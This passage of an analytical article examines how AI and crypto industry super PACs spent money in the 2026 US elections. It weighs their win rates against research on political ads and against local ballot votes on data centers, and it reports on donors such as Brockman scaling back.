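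The table lists the close general elections in which either network had spent money, according to Sataua and to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. In three cases the money was spent only in the primary, but the November result decided who went to Congress.

| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R) | none | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
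| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | none | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Buckhout (R), primary only | none | Buckhout lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Colorado, 8th District | none | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
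| Alabama, 2nd District | none | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), primary only | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | none | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), primary only | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

The candidates' parties are enough to explain how seven of these eight bets turned out. Bets on the Democratic side won and those on the Republican side lost, except in Nebraska, where Ricketts faced an independent. The donors' views on AI explain much less. In Florida, the network that wants light regulation backed the winner, while the network that wants stronger safeguards backed the loser.

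According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Public First nevertheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Stan's own summary, less flattering to Public First, was that most of the Republicans either side backed in the closest races lost.

A smaller conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, did no better. White reports that it spent just over $1 million on the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa, and that all three lost. In Kansas it backed the Republican senator Roger Marshall, who also lost, with one of the few ads that discussed AI openly. The ad promoted the technology and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit".

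Sledge compared campaign filings with independent race ratings in late October and found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Stan cites WIRED's reporting that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". That may well be right, but the networks may also have other reasons to stay out of close general elections. The parties and their allies already spend heavily on those races, so another million buys less there than in a primary. Those races also decide which party runs Congress, so a network that wants friends in both parties has good reason to avoid them.

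If the networks avoided close races for fear of a backlash, the November results understate that backlash, because the candidates most likely to suffer from it never got the money.

### What a win rate hides

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White separated the races by competitiveness and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, and 10 of 18 competitive ones. Her totals are slightly lower than Fairshake's, perhaps because the two counts treat a race or two differently. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed losing candidates.

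A group can achieve a high win rate by spending a little on many candidates who are already likely to win. If it backs 74 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning, it should expect about 72 victories even if it never buys an ad. The 18 competitive races are more informative. Fairshake's candidates won ten of them, compared with the nine or so expected by chance.

The 92% win rate isn't evidence that the group's ads worked, though they might have helped some weaker candidates win. Backing safe candidates raises the group's win rate and also rewards members of Congress who will be in office next year.

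White's tracker labels a race "goal achieved" if the donors got the outcome they wanted, whether or not they helped bring it about. Citation Needed's *Elections* uses race ratings from the Cook Political Report as of late October. A race counts as competitive if Cook rated it a toss-up or only leaning toward one party.

Leading the Future's record also looks better across all its races than in the close ones. Tech Influence Watch lists its spending in 50 races. Jackson, Graham, Flint and Buckhout all lost, so it won at best 46 of the 50, or 92%, the same rate Fairshake claimed. In the four close general elections in the table, it got the result it wanted only once, in Moskowitz's race, and that race may not count as close because it isn't on White's list of competitive contests. About $260,000 of the $6.2 million it spent on those four races, or 4%, went to the winning side.

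Public First got the result it wanted in two of its four close general elections. Those two races accounted for about a third of the $2.7 million it spent on all four. Before November, it had succeeded in ten of eleven races, or 91%.

I wouldn't be right to read much into the difference between one out of four and two out of four.

Four coin tosses produce at most one head nearly a third of the time. Also, three of the eight bets were primary spending that had already achieved its aim, because Buckhout, Marques and Ricketts all won their nominations.

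Crypto and AI groups together got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 primaries that White scored, but many of those candidates were incumbents or clear favorites, so the record is weak evidence that the money helped. Fairshake's 18 competitive races included four general elections, of which it won one, so it must have won about nine of the 14 competitive primaries. That is a respectable record, and better than its record in November. Nobody has published a comparable list of competitive primaries for the AI networks.

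### What political ads can do

Researchers have tested political persuasion by choosing at random which voters a campaign tries to reach. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) pooled 40 of these field experiments and added nine new ones. Its best estimate of campaigns' effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Campaigns could sometimes persuade people months ahead, but the effect had faded by election day.

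Most of those experiments tested canvassing, phone calls and mail, whereas super PACs rely heavily on television and online ads. The evidence that television ads win support is slightly stronger. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign randomized where and when some of its early ads ran in 2006. Perry's support rose sharply where the ads aired, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week.

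In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 ads on some 34,000 people. Seeing an ad moved people's intended vote by an average of 0.7 percentage points. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw studied actual election results from 2000 to 2018 and found that advertising affected them, much more in lower-profile contests than in presidential ones.

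Graham lost by 4.4 points, and on these estimates $4.8 million was unlikely to change the result. But the same research is also a problem for O'Farrell, because if ads barely move voters in a general election, an opponent's ads about AI money will usually barely move them either. When a candidate loses by several points, the effects of the donors' help and of the backlash against it are both likely to be smaller than the margin.

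Primaries are different, mainly because all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't choose by party as most can in November. Voters have often never heard of the candidates, and an ad may supply much of what they know. Turnout is also lower, so it takes fewer persuaded voters to change the result. Kalla and Broockman did find that campaigns could change votes in primaries and ballot measures. The AI networks spent most of their money in primaries, where it had the best chance of working and where O'Farrell's claim that it won't work is therefore weakest.

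### Signs of a backlash

The NBC and Gallup polls leave little doubt that Americans are uneasy about AI and data centers. But O'Farrell's prediction also depends on voters holding AI money against the candidates who benefit from it.

A poll that asks people whether they would think less of a candidate backed by the industry can't settle whether the money turned voters away, because the question gives them information that most voters never get. Experiments on disclosure are more useful. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) found that ads from an unfamiliar group persuaded people more than a candidate's own ads did, but that this advantage disappeared once viewers learned about the group's donors. That finding doesn't establish a backlash, in which the ads would lose votes for the candidate they support.

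Nida Allam, like Andrews in South Carolina, evidently thought the subject was worth raising. In a North Carolina Democratic primary, she attacked Representative Valerie Foushee for having the support of pro-Israel and pro-AI PACs. The two were in a tight race on election night, according to Semafor's *In the year’s first primaries, both right and left make gains*. Allam had also run the year's first ad against the war in Iran, so AI money was at most one of several reasons for the close result.

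Sherrod Brown made data centers a central part of his campaign to return to the Senate from Ohio, and called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Brown won, but he was attacking a position on data centers, and most of the technology money against him came from crypto.

Voters gave their clearest verdict on anything connected with AI in local ballot measures on data centers. In April, Port Washington, a Wisconsin city with a large data center project, voted by about two to one to restrict future projects (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). In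 November, communities in ten states voted on 41 measures, and 40 went against the data centers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

Ohio had 21 of the ballot measures on data centers, and Illinois had seven. Voters in the Ohio communities of Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua approved outright bans, while four others in the state banned centers that use more than 25 megawatts. The only exception to the votes against data centers was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) relays a Bloomberg headline that describes this as a town voting in favor of data centers, though the vote was only about the extra reviews.

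These places aren't a random sample, because a town is more likely to hold such a vote if a developer has already upset people there. But the hostility extends beyond them. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers.

These votes are weak evidence for O'Farrell's prediction. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters were concerned about electricity costs and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports concerns about utility bills and pollution. A person can oppose a data center because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without having any view on safety reports from AI developers, or on who paid for a candidate's ads.

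Anger over data centers also did not always decide elections. Kansas Republicans nominated Ty Masterson despite attacks over tax incentives that had helped bring data centers to the state, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*. In the same round of August primaries, a Republican in Festus, Missouri, won a county nomination after criticizing how officials had communicated about a $6 billion project there. His rivals had no recorded position on the project.

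The ballot measures are better evidence that Leading the Future misjudged the public. Building the Future, its committee for candidates who support data centers, spent $2.5 million and began running ads in mid-October. About three weeks later, voters rejected data centers in almost every place where they were on the ballot.

### Crypto's method in a Democratic year

Piper gives a more specific reason for the industry to fail, arguing that crypto's method needs an issue voters ignore. Fairshake could attack its opponents safely because hardly anyone would rally behind a politician over digital assets. Once voters care about an issue, they learn from the attack that a candidate is on their side. She describes Leading the Future as "a bet against AI's own importance", made by people who are building the technology.

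Crypto money also lost in November, when that explanation implies it should have kept winning. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general elections, and crypto groups spent $64 million in Ohio but failed to keep Brown out of the Senate. Ohio isn't a perfect test, because Brown had tied his opponent to data centers, which voters did care about. But Fairshake's candidates also lost House races in Michigan and Wisconsin.

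Axios judged in July that candidates were "not definitively winning or losing on the AI issue alone". That is consistent with Blue Rose Research's polling, in which AI ranked low among voters' concerns.

Leading the Future's choice of whom to attack is better evidence for Piper's view. Tech Influence Watch reports that the network spent $8.2 million against candidates in total, and gives the same figure for Bores alone. So the network used Fairshake's method of punishment once, was outspent by Bores's allies, and for the rest of the year spent money only on supporting candidates. It may have found no other target worth the money. Still, it had money left, and it acted as one would expect if its leaders had come to agree with Piper.

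The simplest explanation for the November losses is the national swing to the Democrats, who won congressional districts that Trump had carried by double digits in 2024 (Quarshie, 2026, *Accidental winners from the midterm elections*). Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, read the results as a rejection of Trump's agenda, driven in large part by the Iran war and rising costs. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war (Quarshie, 2026, *Vance blames GOP midterm loss on Iran war*).

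Brown's results in Ohio show how much the national mood can matter. He lost in 2024, when Trump was on the ballot, and won two years later against considerably more crypto money. His opponent had changed too, but the ads are unlikely to have become bad enough to explain the difference.

South Carolina is the most likely place to find an effect of AI money beyond the swing. Trump had carried the state by about 18 points, so Andrews's victory was a shift of about 22 points. In Nebraska, where Trump had won by about 20, Ricketts won by 6.6, a shift of about 14. The nickname "Data Center Darline" may account for some of the difference. But Ricketts was an incumbent facing an independent, and Kansas, which Trump had won by 16 points, also elected a Democratic senator even though AI groups had spent only $81,000 there.

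Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped the Democrats win. If so, the backlash caused part of the swing, and subtracting the swing from the results would hide some of the effect O'Farrell predicted. But the Iran war and the cost of living affected every race in the country, and rising electricity bills would have hurt the party in power whether or not voters connected them with AI. Separating the backlash from these other causes would require comparing Republicans who had AI money with similar Republicans who didn't, and too few Republicans with AI money were in close races to learn much.

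### The donors pull back

Some donors had lost enthusiasm well before November. Leading the Future told The New York Times in February that the second half of Greg and Anna Brockman's $50 million pledge would arrive by the end of March, but it never came. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a June Slack message that the couple had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". Their decision, which the Times made public on September 30, explains why the second gift is missing from the network's filings.

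Brockman's stated reason concerned OpenAI, not voters. He wrote that he felt terrible about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and distracting people there. OpenAI employees had criticized his gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and in July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the rival Guardrails Alliance. That group claimed that pressure from inside and outside the company had changed his mind. The payment was already overdue before most of the year's primaries, so a string of defeats can't have been the cause.

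OpenAI also distanced itself somewhat from the network. Ten days before Brockman's message, it wrote that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* says the company has given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign.

By early October, even the industry's biggest tycoons were holding back because their spending might do candidates more harm than good, according to *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026). Sam Liccardo had refused Leading the Future's money in April because of a similar worry.

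Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated this as a confession, but Altman was mostly describing other people's money, since his company hadn't given any. He also spoke a month before the election, so he wasn't reacting to the November results. His remark shows that someone with strong reason to want light regulation thought the spending had failed, even while Leading the Future had a nearly perfect record in the primaries.

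The network finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank, more than twice what it had spent against Bores.
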